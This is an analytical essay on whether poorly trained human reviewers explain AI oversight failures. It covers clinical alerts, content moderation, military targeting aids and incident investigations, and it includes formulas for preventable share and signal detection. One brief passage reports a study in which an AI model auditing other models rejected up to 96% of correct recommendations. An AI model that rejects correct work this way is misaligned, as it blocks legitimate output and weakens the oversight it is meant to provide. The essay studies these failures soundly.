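# How much of AI oversight failure is due to poorly trained human reviewers

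## What human reviewers of AI do, how they fail and what training means

Human oversight of artificial intelligence (AI) means having a person check what an AI system produces before anyone acts on it. Hospitals ask doctors to weigh a computer's warning about a prescription, social media companies ask moderators to look at posts that software has flagged, and armed forces ask officers to examine targets that an algorithm has proposed. A reviewer is a person in this position, who can accept, change or reject the output. Many of the systems are decision aids, which recommend a judgement or an action and leave the decision to a person.

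Governments rely heavily on human oversight of algorithms. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2021) surveyed 41 laws, guidance documents and manuals that prescribe or recommend it. Yet oversight often fails because reviewers let a machine's errors stand, and sometimes because they replace a correct output with a wrong one. An obvious remedy is better training, which legislators have begun to require. How much training can help depends on which part of the reviewer's job goes wrong.

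*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) divides the reviewer's job into monitoring and intervening. To monitor well, a reviewer must have the relevant information, notice it and interpret it correctly. To intervene, the reviewer needs skill, authority, the willingness to act and an action that is feasible in the time available. Training could plausibly improve noticing, interpreting and skill, but it cannot supply missing information or give the reviewer more time.

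### From output to decision

One example of human review is a physician responding to a drug alert. *Protocol for a Single-Arm Pilot Clinical Trial* describes *DEMONSTRATE*, a pilot at the University of Florida's health system that uses a machine-learning model to identify patients at high risk of an opioid overdose. When a primary-care physician signs an opioid prescription for one of these patients, the software checks whether naloxone, the drug that reverses an overdose, was ordered or dispensed in the past year. If it finds no record of this, an alert recommends naloxone and lists three steps: improve the patient's pain and mental health treatment, discuss the risks, and offer naloxone yearly. The physician can accept the default choice, "Order Naloxone", or override it, in whatever time the consultation leaves. Some hospitals add another reviewer. At the hospital studied in *Overall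 performance of a drug–drug interaction clinical decision support system*, pharmacists review overrides of very severe drug-interaction alerts and can recommend a change.

A diagnostic suggestion gives the reviewer more evidence to check than a risk score does. In an example from Gaube and colleagues, an AI tool analyses a head scan for bleeding, highlights suspect regions and gives a probability. The radiologist or emergency clinician looks at the same scan, often under time pressure, and can override the finding and rewrite the report. A senior radiologist may audit the decisions later. The radiologist can compare the tool's finding with the scan, whereas a physician given a risk score has only the patient and the chart.

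On a social media platform, the output is usually a score from a classifier, software that sorts content into categories. If the score marks a post as probable hate speech but is too low for automatic removal, the post joins a queue for a moderator. The moderator sees the text or image, the rule it may break and perhaps some of the surrounding conversation, then leaves the post up, removes it or passes it to a specialist, often in well under a minute. The weak point may be what Gaube calls information, because the same word can be a slur in one community and a joke in another, and the moderator may not be able to see which community the post comes from. Speed targets matter too, since they can reward moderators for agreeing with the classifier.

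Several people may handle an AI system's output on a proposed military target before anyone acts on it. The United States' Maven Smart System combines computer vision, machine learning and data from many sources to help staff identify targets, and a commander then decides. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) describes its reported use in the US-Israeli war against Iran, where information that once took hours or days to reach senior commanders arrived in minutes. Before that war, an Army corps using Maven with twenty people matched the performance of a targeting cell from the 2003 Iraq invasion that needed more than two thousand support staff. Reviewers can reject a proposed target or ask for more intelligence, but there are far fewer of them for each target.

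How long reviewers have for each decision is disputed. According to early reporting, human operators of Lavender, an Israeli system that generated potential targets in Gaza, had only seconds for each decision. Kahn and colleagues think this was probably wrong, and attribute the system's use to the confidence levels that commanders were willing to accept. If they are right, operators' training had limited effect on the outcome, because commanders had already set the threshold.

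### Errors, and the habits behind them

A person makes a commission error by following a machine's wrong recommendation. Green recounts that Detroit police did this when they arrested a man based solely on a clearly incorrect facial recognition match. An omission error is missing a problem because the machine did not flag it, as when a radiologist misses a small bleed on a scan because the software highlighted nothing.

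Reviewers also make wrong overrides, rejecting machine outputs that were correct. In 1988 the crew of the warship USS *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655, a civilian airliner. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the plane as civilian, but the crew rejected the identification.

An override is not in itself a mistake, though computer records can make it look like one. *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert* found that physicians overrode more than half of the blood pressure alerts studied, most often because they meant to repeat the measurement, review the chart or talk to the patient. *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Alanazi, Alalawi and Aldosari, 2023) found that the most common reason for overriding was "Will Monitor as Recommended", which is closer to taking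 the advice than to refusing it.

Researchers give separate names to the overlapping habits of mind behind these errors. Automation bias is the tendency to give a machine's output more weight than its accuracy and the other evidence warrant. For example, in a study that Green cites, police in London judged live facial recognition matches to be correct three times as often as they were. Complacency is checking a machine too little, typically while busy with something else. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) gives the example of Jon McNeill, then Tesla's president, who tested the company's Autopilot driver-assistance system in 2016 and drove past exits because he was absorbed in emails and calls.

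Loss of vigilance is the decline of attention over time when very little happens, even without a competing task. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) gives the example of plant operators whose managers make them keep a log to stay alert, but people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

Alert fatigue, in which people respond less to warnings when many are frequent, repeated or irrelevant, looks like the reverse of automation bias. False alarms can make overriding a habit, according to *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions*, and clinicians then dismiss true alarms too. Training that makes reviewers more suspicious will probably reduce commission errors but increase wrong overrides, so a course can look successful if its evaluators count only commission errors.

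### Five things that go by the name of training

Professional skill is the ability to do a task, such as reading a head scan, without AI. A reviewer who lacks this skill has nothing to compare the AI's output with. AI literacy is general knowledge of how AI systems work and fail, rather than skill with one system or in one profession. The US Military Academy at West Point teaches AI fundamentals to all its cadets, including those majoring in English.

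Reviewers can also learn the limits of one particular system, which is a separate kind of knowledge. A radiologist might learn that a certain tool misses small bleeds near the skull, or that its developers never tested it on children. How fully these limits can be taught depends on the type of system. ARI's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) contrasts older weapons such as Patriot and Aegis, which run on fixed rules that engineers can trace, with machine-learning systems, whose behaviour can't be reliably predicted in conditions unlike their training data. An instructor can teach the known weaknesses of a machine-learning system, but nobody has a complete list.

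Failure practice is training in which reviewers have to catch some real or staged errors of the system they will oversee, rather than only being told that errors occur. Refresher training repeats any of this after an interval or when the system changes. Tesla offered drivers no training or certification when it recalled two million cars in December 2023 through a software update meant to keep drivers engaged. Instead, it provided a text summary that drivers could ignore.

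Experience alone is none of these things. Someone who has used a reliable tool for five years has seen thousands of correct outputs and few errors, and may never have learned about the errors they missed. Kahn and colleagues, in the 2024 brief, warn that experience alone can leave drivers with the wrong level of trust in automated cars, and that slight familiarity with a technology can make people overconfident. Bainbridge thinks the effect on skill is even worse, because a formerly expert operator who has spent years watching an automatic system may now be an inexperienced one.

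Real programmes combine these elements, so it is hard to tell which one caused an effect. West Point cadets, for example, receive military instruction and AI teaching together. Their trust in an algorithm was better calibrated than that of members of the public of similar age and education, but Kahn and colleagues say they cannot definitively prove that training was the reason.

### Over-reliance as a training problem

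Even so, they write that automation bias is "primarily a human factors and training issue". The 2024 brief by Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita makes this case more fully, describing automation bias as challenging but "tractable". It points to hundreds of incidents in which organisations deployed automated systems without adequate training, clear communication about limits, or policies for use. If drivers learn what their car can do from optional release notes, their mistakes reveal little about how well-prepared people could perform. The brief therefore recommends qualification standards for users' understanding of a system.

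Its most persuasive evidence compares how the US Army used Patriot and the US Navy used AEGIS, both highly automated air defence systems. According to the brief, the Army tended to trust the machine, while the Navy tended to trust the human. If technology alone determined how people behave, the two services should have had more similar habits. They differed in training and certification, but also in doctrine and operating procedures, so the comparison doesn't show how much each contributed.

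Child-welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, use an algorithm that scores families for risk. An evaluation that Green cites found that the staff were able to override many of its errors. This is direct evidence that some reviewers can do the job, and perhaps others can learn to.

Another argument from Kahn and colleagues seems weaker. They cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which reported that people make more automation bias errors with a consistently accurate machine than with one whose accuracy varies. They take this as a sign that the problem lies with people and their training. The finding does show that the human response matters, but it supports the opposite view at least as well, because it means that people get worse at monitoring a machine as the machine gets better.

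### Monitoring as a task people do badly

That opposite view goes back to Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London who wrote about industrial plants and flight decks. Designers automate what they can and leave the operator with the rest, chiefly watching for trouble and taking over when it comes. Bainbridge argues from vigilance research that the watching is hopeless, because even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a source where very little happens. An alarm can do the watching instead, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm fails.

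Taking over is also hard because operators' skills and knowledge fade without frequent use. Classroom teaching without practical exercises does little to help, since operators will not understand or remember much of it. Yet operators usually take over when something has gone wrong, which is when they need more skill than average.

Bainbridge argues that engineers install the computer because it decides better than the operator, and then ask the operator to check its decisions. The computer works faster and takes more into account, so the operator cannot follow it step by step and can only judge whether its results look acceptable. But if human judgement was not good enough to make the decision, it is unclear what the operator should judge by. She concludes that the human monitor "has been given an impossible task".

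This does not fully apply to every AI reviewer. It fits a clerk who receives a risk score and has no other information to check it against. It fits less well for a radiologist, who has the scan, or a physician who knows something about the patient that the record omits. Bainbridge still recommends simulator practice and short periods of hands-on control, and remarks that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in training because their operators so rarely have to act. But she notes that nobody can teach the unknown properties of a system, so instructors have to teach general strategies for the unexpected. This limit is probably more serious for machine-learning systems than it was for the automated systems of 1983.

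*Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) reviews studies of complacency and automation bias, which researchers had mostly treated as separate problems, and traces both to attention. A person with several tasks has to divide their attention, and it is sensible to give less of it to a machine that is nearly always right. The reviewer consults the underlying data less often, or looks at it without taking it in. Usually nothing bad follows, which makes the next check a little less likely. When the machine finally errs, the reviewer misses a problem it didn't flag (an omission error) or follows its bad advice (a commission error).

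On their reading, complacency affects both experts and novices, and simple practice does not overcome it. Automation bias also affects both groups, and training or instructions do not prevent it. This is the strongest evidence against the training view, because it comes from experiments and includes skilled people. However, if reviewers stop looking because nothing ever seems to go wrong, staged errors might restore some of their attention. Simple practice with a reliable machine does not test that possibility.

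Green used these findings to criticize the 41 policy documents. Twenty of them restrict decisions made "solely" by machine, a rule an agency can satisfy by having a person rubber-stamp the output. Another 14 stress human discretion, although people tend to override algorithms in harmful ways. For example, judges in several US jurisdictions frequently override recommendations to release defendants, and so detain more people. The remaining seven ask for "meaningful" oversight without defining it. Green argues that the usual components of such oversight don't make it effective, because explanations of an algorithm's output can increase trust in the output even when it is wrong, and automation bias persists after training and explicit instructions to verify.

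Green also objects to how blame was assigned after the wrongful arrest in Detroit. The police chief faulted sloppy investigative work, and the department disciplined the detective and the commanding officer, even though the chief had admitted that the facial recognition system was wrong 96% of the time. Calling such a case a training failure blames the people with the least say over which system they use.

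Green is more careful about training than the overall verdict suggests. The paper reports no training experiment of its own and relies on Parasuraman and Manzey and a 1999 study for its claim that training can alleviate some aspects of automation bias but cannot eliminate it. It calls the upper limit of human oversight "an open empirical question" and lists operator training among the measures that researchers should evaluate. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita could accept that much, since they too say that a human in the loop cannot prevent every accident. The remaining disagreement is over whether good training would remove most of these failures or only a few, and whether it would do so for a reviewer with forty seconds and no independent evidence or only for one with a scan and time to read it.

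## How to work out the share of failures due to training

The dispute over how much training can do is partly a dispute about a number. The preventable share is the fraction of oversight failures that a given training would remove if nothing else changed. Let m0 be the rate at which reviewers let AI errors through before the training, and m1 the rate afterwards. Then:

preventable share = (m0 − m1) / m0

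If reviewers miss 40% of a system's errors before a training course and 30% after it, the share of failures due to poor training is 10/40, or 25%. If they had missed 90% before the course, the same ten-point drop would give a share of only 11%.

Epidemiologists use the same fraction to work out how much of a disease is due to a risk factor. *Estimating and displaying population attributable fractions using the R package* (Ferguson and O'Connell, 2024) illustrates it with an imaginary Ireland that is like the real one except that nobody smokes. If 12% of heart failure is attributable to smoking, the imaginary country has 12% fewer cases. For oversight, poor training takes the place of smoking, so m1 should describe the same reviewers facing the same errors at the same pace, with only their training changed. The comparison also needs to specify the training course, because an hour's lecture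 and a month of practice with failures will prevent different shares of failures.

If some reviewers have already taken the course, it can prevent failures only among the rest. Suppose the untrained reviewers account for 60% of all failures and the course would halve their failures. The share of all failures due to poor training is then 0.6 × 0.5, or 30%.

### Why a finding of poor training does not give the share

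Investigators who find that a reviewer was poorly trained have identified one condition under which an error got through, but they have not shown that a well-trained reviewer would have caught it. *Unraveling Causality*, a review of methods in epidemiology, separates the two questions as "why does it happen?" and "what if?". To estimate the share of failures that better training would have prevented, investigators need to answer the "what if" question.

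The answers differ because most failures have several causes. *The causal pie model* illustrates this with an example from the epidemiologist Kenneth Rothman. The lights at home shine because there is a bulb, a wire, a closed switch, a power grid and a power source. If any one were missing, there would be no light, so each is 100% responsible and the total is 500%. Similarly, a poorly trained radiologist might rush through a scan and miss a bleed. If either better training or a slower look would have prevented the miss, an investigator can correctly attribute the whole failure to each cause. *Disease Attribution to Multiple Exposures Using Aggregate Data* cites real estimates in which five risk factors' shares of oesophageal cancer deaths add up to 115.8%.

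Training can also be deficient without changing the outcome. If the rush alone was enough to cause the miss, a better-trained radiologist would have missed the bleed too. *Sufficient component cause simulations* notes that one case can contain several complete sets of causes. A cause can then play a part in a larger share of cases than removing it would prevent.

Another weakness of hospital inquiries is that they tend to focus on individuals. *Exploring the "Black Box" of Recommendation Generation*, a review of local healthcare investigations, found that fewer than 7% of their recommendations were strong or aimed at the system, such as standardising equipment or simplifying a process. *Our first review* reports that when panels in Hong Kong's public hospitals identified staff behaviour as a root cause, they generally recommended discussing the incident, re-educating the staff or giving one-off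 training. One panel blamed a wrong dose of the antibiotic gentamicin partly on unclear communication between a nurse, a dispenser and a pharmacist. It recommended presenting the incident at a training forum and a nurses' meeting, but did not explain how the communication had broken down. A recommendation to train people is therefore weak evidence that a lack of training caused the failure.

### What a reviewer needs to catch an error

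To catch an error, a reviewer needs evidence, ability, attention and time, a motive and authority. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, reduce these needs to four conditions, all of which an effective reviewer must meet:

- Causal power is the ability to change what the system does or what follows from it. A reviewer whose objections nobody acts on does not have it.
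- Epistemic access is knowing enough about the situation, including the risk and which action would reduce it.
- Self-control is the ability to choose an action and carry it out. Exhaustion can remove it, and so can a job so dull that a normal person's mind wanders.
- Fitting intentions means wanting to reduce the risk.

Sterz and colleagues think that training could "in principle" help with all four. It can teach people to interpret evidence, notice when they are losing concentration, use the controls and understand what the job requires. But teaching reviewers to use a stop button doesn't help if the system doesn't have one. Their list of obstacles also includes time pressure, badly designed jobs and conflicting roles, which managers have to fix. A hiring manager's roles may conflict, for example, if they have to prevent unfairness while inviting only the candidates who look best on paper.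 Reviewers who must justify every override in writing may let an output stand even when they doubt it.

Skilled people can run out of time even when they have all the evidence. In workshops described in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025), computer scientists and psychologists had 20 minutes to check an AI system's marks on 82 student answers, less than 15 seconds each. They had sample solutions and knew the subject. Many tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. They preferred more selective approaches, such as using what they knew of the AI's weaknesses to look for marks it had wrongly awarded. A course could teach such approaches, so training can sometimes make up for a shortage of time, though probably not all of it.

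Missing evidence limits the share of failures that training could prevent. If reviewers miss 30 errors, and 12 of those left no trace in anything the reviewers could see, then perfect training in reading the evidence could prevent at most 18, or 60%.

### When training and time depend on each other

The same training course can lead to two very different estimates of the share of failures due to training, and an invented example shows why. An AI system makes 50 errors, and the number that reviewers miss depends on both their training and their pace.

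| Errors missed, out of 50 | Untrained | Trained |
|---|---|---|
| Hurried | 30 | 28 |
| Unhurried | 20 | 8 |

The reviewers are currently hurried and untrained. Training alone prevents 2 of their 30 failures, or 7%. If managers first give them more time, the failures fall to 20, and the same training then prevents 12 of those, or 60%. Training could have this larger effect if it taught reviewers to compare each output with the original records, which they cannot do in a few seconds. A manager who cannot change the pace should expect training to prevent 7% of failures.

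Training reviewers prevents 2 failures, giving them more time prevents 10, and doing both prevents 22. At least 10 of the 22 are therefore prevented only when reviewers have both, so there is no basis for attributing those 10 to poor training rather than to lack of time.

One way to divide the credit between training and extra time is to average the number of failures each prevents over the two possible orders. Training prevents 2 failures if it comes first and 12 if it comes after the extra time, an average of 7. Extra time prevents 10 if it comes first and 20 if it comes after training, an average of 15. Training therefore gets credit for 7 of the 22 failures removed (32%), or 23% of the original 30 failures.

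Ferguson and O'Connell consider this average the most convincing way to divide a joint effect, because the parts always add up to the whole. It covers every possible order of the causes, so three causes have six orders and five have 120. *Partitioning the population attributable fraction for a sequential chain of effects* cites a study in which smoking accounted for 41.2% of chronic cough, and smoking and workplace dust together for 51.2%, so dust gets only 10% if smoking is counted first. The average is a fair convention for sharing credit but a poor forecast of what each change will achieve, because an employer will make the changes in one particular order or make only one of them.

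### Better discrimination or more suspicion

A reviewer who rejected every output would let no errors through, and the formula would give a preventable share of 100%. Evaluators therefore have to count wrong overrides as well as missed errors.

Signal detection theory, a standard way of analysing how people tell a signal from noise, combines the two counts. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, propose using it for people who oversee AI. It separates sensitivity, which is how well a reviewer can tell wrong outputs from correct ones, from response bias, which is how readily the reviewer reports an error given the same evidence. Let H be the proportion of wrong outputs that the reviewer rejects, and F the proportion of correct outputs that the reviewer rejects. The function z converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve, so that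 50% becomes 0 and 40% becomes −0.25. Then:

sensitivity: d′ = z(H) − z(F)

criterion: c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

A higher d′ means better discrimination, and a lower c means that the reviewer rejects more readily. Suppose that the hurried, untrained reviewers from the example also see 1,000 correct outputs and reject 50 of them. The table compares two imaginary training courses to show the difference between d′ and c.

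| | Before training | After a course that only raises suspicion | After a course that only improves discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI errors missed, out of 50 | 30 | 15 | 15 |
| Correct outputs rejected, out of 1,000 | 50 | 193 | 8 |
| Total oversight failures | 80 | 208 | 23 |
| d′ | 1.39 | 1.39 | 2.95 |
| c | 0.95 | 0.17 | 0.95 |

The formula gives both courses a preventable share of 50%. But the course that raises suspicion adds 143 wrong overrides to catch 15 more errors, because correct outputs are much more common than wrong ones. That could still be worthwhile if a missed error does more than about nine and a half times (143/15) as much harm as a wrong override.

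In *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), Chen, Zheng and colleagues found a similar shift in AI models that check other models' work. They gave five language models restaurant recommendations to audit, along with the evidence needed to expose any error, and varied how much detail each recommendation included about how it had been checked. The detection rate stayed between 99.3% and 100% across the five models. But as the accounts of checking grew more detailed, the share of correct recommendations that one model rejected rose from 58% to 96%. People may react differently.

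Overall accuracy can also hide the problem. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) argues that studies of people using AI often measure performance and agreement without checking whether the design has changed how much evidence people require. Asking reviewers why they rejected an output is a useful safeguard. Chen and colleagues recorded whether their models named the actual fault, a test that a merely suspicious reviewer should often fail.

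Small tests need a correction, because z is infinite at 0% and 100%. *Weighing votes in human-machine collaboration for hazard recognition* (2022), which measured how well people distinguish hazardous from safe images, replaces a perfect score on n trials with (n − 0.5)/n, so ten catches out of ten count as 95%.

### What each kind of study can show

Incident databases are the weakest source for estimating the preventable share. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) used three language models to label 1,339 entries in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported harms. All three models labelled 147 entries (11%) as overreliance. The 11% is a fraction of reported incidents, whereas m0 is a fraction of all the AI errors reviewers faced, including those they caught. The definition of overreliance also covered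 cases where an organisation used AI as the sole decision-maker, so some entries may have involved no reviewer. A human coder agreed with the models on 78 of 100 sampled entries, and Ibrahim and colleagues consider the labels good enough only for describing trends.

The reported incidents are also not a fair sample. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) lists five steps before an event enters a public database. Someone must detect the harm, recognise it as an AI failure, record it and report it, and then the database must pick up the report. Dramatic harm to well-resourced, English-speaking people is more likely to reach the database than less visible harm, such as a credit-scoring model penalising certain postcodes in a country where no journalist investigates. *From Incidents to Insights* (2025) warns that such data usually reflect how people report incidents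 more than how often incidents occur. Medical device reports have the same problem. The US regulator, the FDA, warns on the page for its device incident database, *Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience*, that the reports alone cannot establish event rates. Even with better reporting, the entries would need more detail. According to *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025), existing databases mostly hold high-level information, which is unlikely to include how well a reviewer was trained.

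An accident investigation is more informative about a single case. It can establish whether the reviewer had the evidence, time and authority to act. If any of these was missing, training alone would not have prevented the failure. A representative set of thorough investigations could also put an upper limit on the share of failures that training would have prevented. If reviewers lacked a certain training in 40% of failures, providing it could have prevented at most 40%. It might have prevented far fewer, and investigations of failures can't show how many because they leave out equally untrained reviewers who caught the error.

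Operating records cover successes as well as failures, and they can show how often reviewers accept or override outputs. They can give m0 only if somebody knows which outputs were wrong, for instance because an employer planted known errors among the ordinary cases. Sometimes it is unclear what counts as wrong. *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, a 2025 paper by Laux and Ruschemeier, gives the example of hiring, where the provider of a system and the employer using it may disagree about what is fair. Agreement with the AI is also a poor measure of reliance, because the reviewer might have reached the same answer alone. Ibrahim and colleagues describe studies that avoid this problem by recording people's own answers first and counting how often they switch after seeing the AI's. When an organisation introduces training, its records can show rates before and after, but changes in software, staffing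 or workload may explain the difference.

Comparisons between trained and untrained groups provide estimates of both m0 and m1, but the groups may differ in other ways. Ferguson and O'Connell give two conditions under which such a comparison yields the true fraction. First, researchers must measure enough about the reviewers and their work that, among those who match on these measures, who gets trained is as good as random. Second, every kind of setting must have some chance of including both trained and untrained reviewers. If all the trained radiologists work in large teaching hospitals, their results are little guide to what training would do in a small rural hospital. The contrast between the Patriot and AEGIS crews does not meet these conditions either.

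Some trials train everyone who takes part and randomise something else, such as whether the AI's advice is right or wrong. These trials measure m1, the miss rate of trained reviewers, well, but they do not measure m0, the miss rate without training. They still put an upper limit on the preventable share, because m0 cannot exceed 100%. If trained reviewers miss 40% of errors, the share their training prevents is at most 60%, and it is exactly 60% only if untrained reviewers would have missed every error. Testing everyone before and after a course provides an m0, but people may improve just from practising the test.

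Trials that randomly assign reviewers to training are the best source. In a large enough trial, the groups should differ in little else, so researchers can calculate the share directly. They also need to include correct outputs so that they can measure wrong overrides. The result applies to the course, reviewers and pace tested. In the invented example, a trial with unhurried volunteers would give a share of 60%, but the same course would prevent only 7% of failures in the hurried workplace. Randomising both training and time would fill all four cells of that table.

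In *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, Langer, Lazar and Baum describe a tension between simple checklists, which may be ineffective, and empirical tests such as these, which take far more resources. A checklist can confirm that reviewers attended a course, but it doesn't measure m0 or m1.

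## Accident investigations of military targeting aids

The public record of accidents in military targeting varies widely in quality. Official inquiries published findings on the airliner that USS *Vincennes* shot down in 1988 and on the friendly-fire shootdowns by Patriot batteries in 2003. Most of the evidence on Israel's Lavender system and the American strike on an Iranian school in 2026 comes from journalists and unnamed officials.

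### The *Vincennes*: correct data, misread

AEGIS, the US Navy's air defence system, follows each aircraft or missile on radar as a "track". The crew or the computer labels each track as friendly, unknown or hostile based on its position, speed, electronic emissions and reply to an automatic radio query called IFF (identification friend or foe).

The *Vincennes* was one of the first ships to use AEGIS. It was fighting Iranian vessels when Iran Air Flight 655 took off. Kahn and colleagues recount in their 2024 brief that the crew had other reasons to expect an attack. Intelligence pointed to an assault that weekend, and an Iraqi jet had struck another American ship, USS *Stark*, a year earlier. AEGIS correctly showed a civilian aircraft climbing, but the crew reported a military aircraft descending, and the ship fired, killing nearly 300 people. The Navy's inquiry concluded that stress, fixation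 on the task and unconscious distortion of the data may have played a major part.

It is less clear whether the crew rejected the machine's output or never took it in. According to the 2024 brief, they "did not seem to recognize the information". In their 2026 paper on West Point cadets, Kahn and colleagues cite that brief but describe a crew that rejected the output and substituted its own judgement. The two accounts call for different remedies. A crew that distrusts a good system needs to learn how reliable it is, but one that misreads a display under fire needs a clearer display or practice reading it under fire.

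The brief treats the shootdown as proof that people trained to be sceptical of a system can still misread it. But its evidence about Navy training is a manual written in 1991, three years later. The manual warned that IFF equipment might be faulty and told crews to send aircraft to look at any contact that did not reply. If time was short, the rule was "we must assume that the contact is an enemy". A crew that had learned this rule in 1988 would have been more ready to fire, but the manual can't show what the *Vincennes* crew had learned.

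Better training alone could plausibly have saved the airliner, because the crew had correct data on their screens and the authority to hold fire. They would have needed practice reading tracks under severe stress. A course on the dangers of trusting machines would not have helped, and might have made them even more likely to discount a correct label.

### Patriot: a wrong label, confirmed

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the Army's Patriot system was involved in three friendly-fire incidents. In one, an American pilot attacked a Patriot battery after mistaking it for an enemy missile site. In the other two, Patriot misclassified coalition aircraft and the batteries fired on them, killing three people.

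In automatic mode, Patriot fires at any threat that meets set criteria unless a person stops it. In semi-automatic mode, it identifies and ranks threats, and a person decides whether to fire. According to Kahn and colleagues, some of the incidents happened in semi-automatic mode, when a person confirmed an engagement against a wrongly identified track. These were commission errors by reviewers who could have prevented the engagements.

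In 2005, the Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, reviewed Patriot's performance. It attributed the accidents to a series of failures, "some human and some machine". The causes it named included Patriot's operating philosophy, protocols, displays and software, which it considered badly suited to the mission. It noted that the Army preferred the automatic mode because it was faster. Army guidance from 2002 made automatic engagement the default and warned that crews would have very little time to decide about a ballistic missile.

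Training was also criticised for emphasising "rote drills" over high-level judgement. Kahn and colleagues think the drills, the guidance and Patriot's success in the 1991 Gulf War together taught operators to react quickly and trust the system. A researcher they quote argues that a semi-automatic system with inadequately trained staff is in practice fully automatic. John Hawley, an Army Research Laboratory psychologist who studied Patriot crews after the shootdowns, also called for better training, but he wanted the Army to reconsider what it automated and what role it gave the operators too.

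Whether training alone would have prevented the deaths depends on what else was on the screen. An operator with better judgement could have refused to confirm the engagement if the aircraft's speed, course or IFF reply contradicted the label. Better judgement would have helped little if the display hid the contradiction, or if the software had mislabelled the track using data that looked right. The Board's criticism of the displays and software suggests that this was at least part of the problem. In automatic mode, the operator would also have had to notice the mistake and halt the engagement before the missile launched, which is much harder than declining to confirm an engagement.

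### Two services, two kinds of mistake

Patriot and AEGIS offer nearly the same modes, from manual identification to firing without human action, so comparing how each service used them is informative. The table shows the contrast Kahn and colleagues draw.

| | Army, with Patriot | Navy, with AEGIS |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred way of working | Automatic engagement by default | Decisions by people |
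| Identifying a track | Left largely to the system | Several qualified officers and sailors, who can do it by hand even in an autonomous mode |
| Training | Criticised as rote drills | A manual that describes how parts of the system can fail |
| Recorded failure | Crews fired on friendly aircraft that the system had misidentified | A crew fired on an airliner that the system had identified correctly |

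Each service made the kind of mistake you would expect from its habits. The Navy's practice might have prevented the Patriot deaths, and a little more of the Army's trust in the machine might have saved Flight 655. In signal detection terms, the crews seem to have differed more in how readily they overruled the machine than in how well they told its right answers from its wrong ones.

Three shootdowns over fifteen years are too few to establish this. The contrast is also less clear than the table suggests, because the 1991 manual's rule for a silent contact leaves a hurried sailor little room for judgement. Even if the pattern is real, the Navy assigned several people to a task the Army left largely to a machine. Without the extra people or the change of default, an Army course in Navy-style scepticism would probably have achieved much less.

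### Lavender: seconds or thresholds

In April 2024 two Israeli news outlets, +972 Magazine and Local Call, published an account of Lavender that cited unnamed intelligence officers. The officers said they spent about 20 seconds on each person the system marked, mainly to confirm that the target was a man. They also said the army had approved Lavender for wide use after a sample check found it about 90% accurate. The army replied that it does not use AI to identify militants, and that its systems are tools for analysts, who must examine each target independently.

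No public inquiry has settled the matter. Kahn and colleagues doubt the claim about seconds and point instead to the thresholds that commanders accepted. They rely on later reporting by the journalist Elizabeth Dwoskin. Their judgement appears in a footnote to a paper on another subject, so it shouldn't carry much weight by itself.

Under either explanation, better training would have made little difference. A trained reviewer who had 20 seconds and checked only the target's sex would have approved nearly all the same wrong names. A reviewer told to apply a low threshold could approve a weak case while following instructions.

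Training would matter more if analysts examine each target independently, as the army says they do, because they would then have the evidence and the time to reject a bad identification. To judge their performance, researchers would need to know how many wrong identifications the analysts caught and how many they let through, but no such figures are public.

### Minab: a school in an old target file

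On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war against Iran, an air strike destroyed the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in the southern city of Minab. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike* (2026) gives one of the fullest accounts. Bombs began falling on Tehran at about 9:40 that morning, and the school's staff called parents to pick up their children early. Some children were still waiting when munitions hit at least five buildings in the walled compound the school shared with a base of the Revolutionary Guard, Iran's paramilitary force. Airwars, a London group that tracks civilian harm in war, identified 157 dead, including 123 children.

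The school building once belonged to the base, and satellite images show that the two were later separated. A wall separating them appeared sometime between 2013 and 2016, according to an Amnesty International analysis cited in Livingstone (2026), *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push*. A Washington Post analysis, republished by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), dates the separate entrances to between mid-2015 and early 2016. An outdoor play area is visible on Google Earth from 2017.

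The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* summarises a Los Angeles Times report that one American analyst flagged the changes in 2019, but in a digital tool that had no link to the official target database. That database, MIDB, dates from the 1980s and relies heavily on manual entry, and its automated replacement is years behind schedule. Staff reviewed the building several times, yet nobody corrected the entry. An unnamed US official gave the Associated Press a similar account, adding that the people who developed targets did not know the building was a school.

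The analyst is the only reviewer in these cases known to have caught the error, but catching it made no difference. In Sterz and colleagues' terms, the analyst had epistemic access but no causal power. Better training in reading satellite images would not have helped at this point, although an instruction to enter every such finding in the official database might have.

There were later chances to catch the mistake. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) reports, citing former officers, that people would normally review such a target again in the 24 to 48 hours before a strike. If they saw an anomaly, they could request a software comparison of satellite images to look for changes. But reviewers who had only the old information and did not compare it with new images had little reason to suspect anything. The military also has an optional procedure,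 called target vetting, for checking the intelligence behind a target. According to The Decoder, a former senior intelligence official called it unthinkable to skip this on the first day of a campaign, but it is unclear whether anyone began it.

### Whether Maven chose the school

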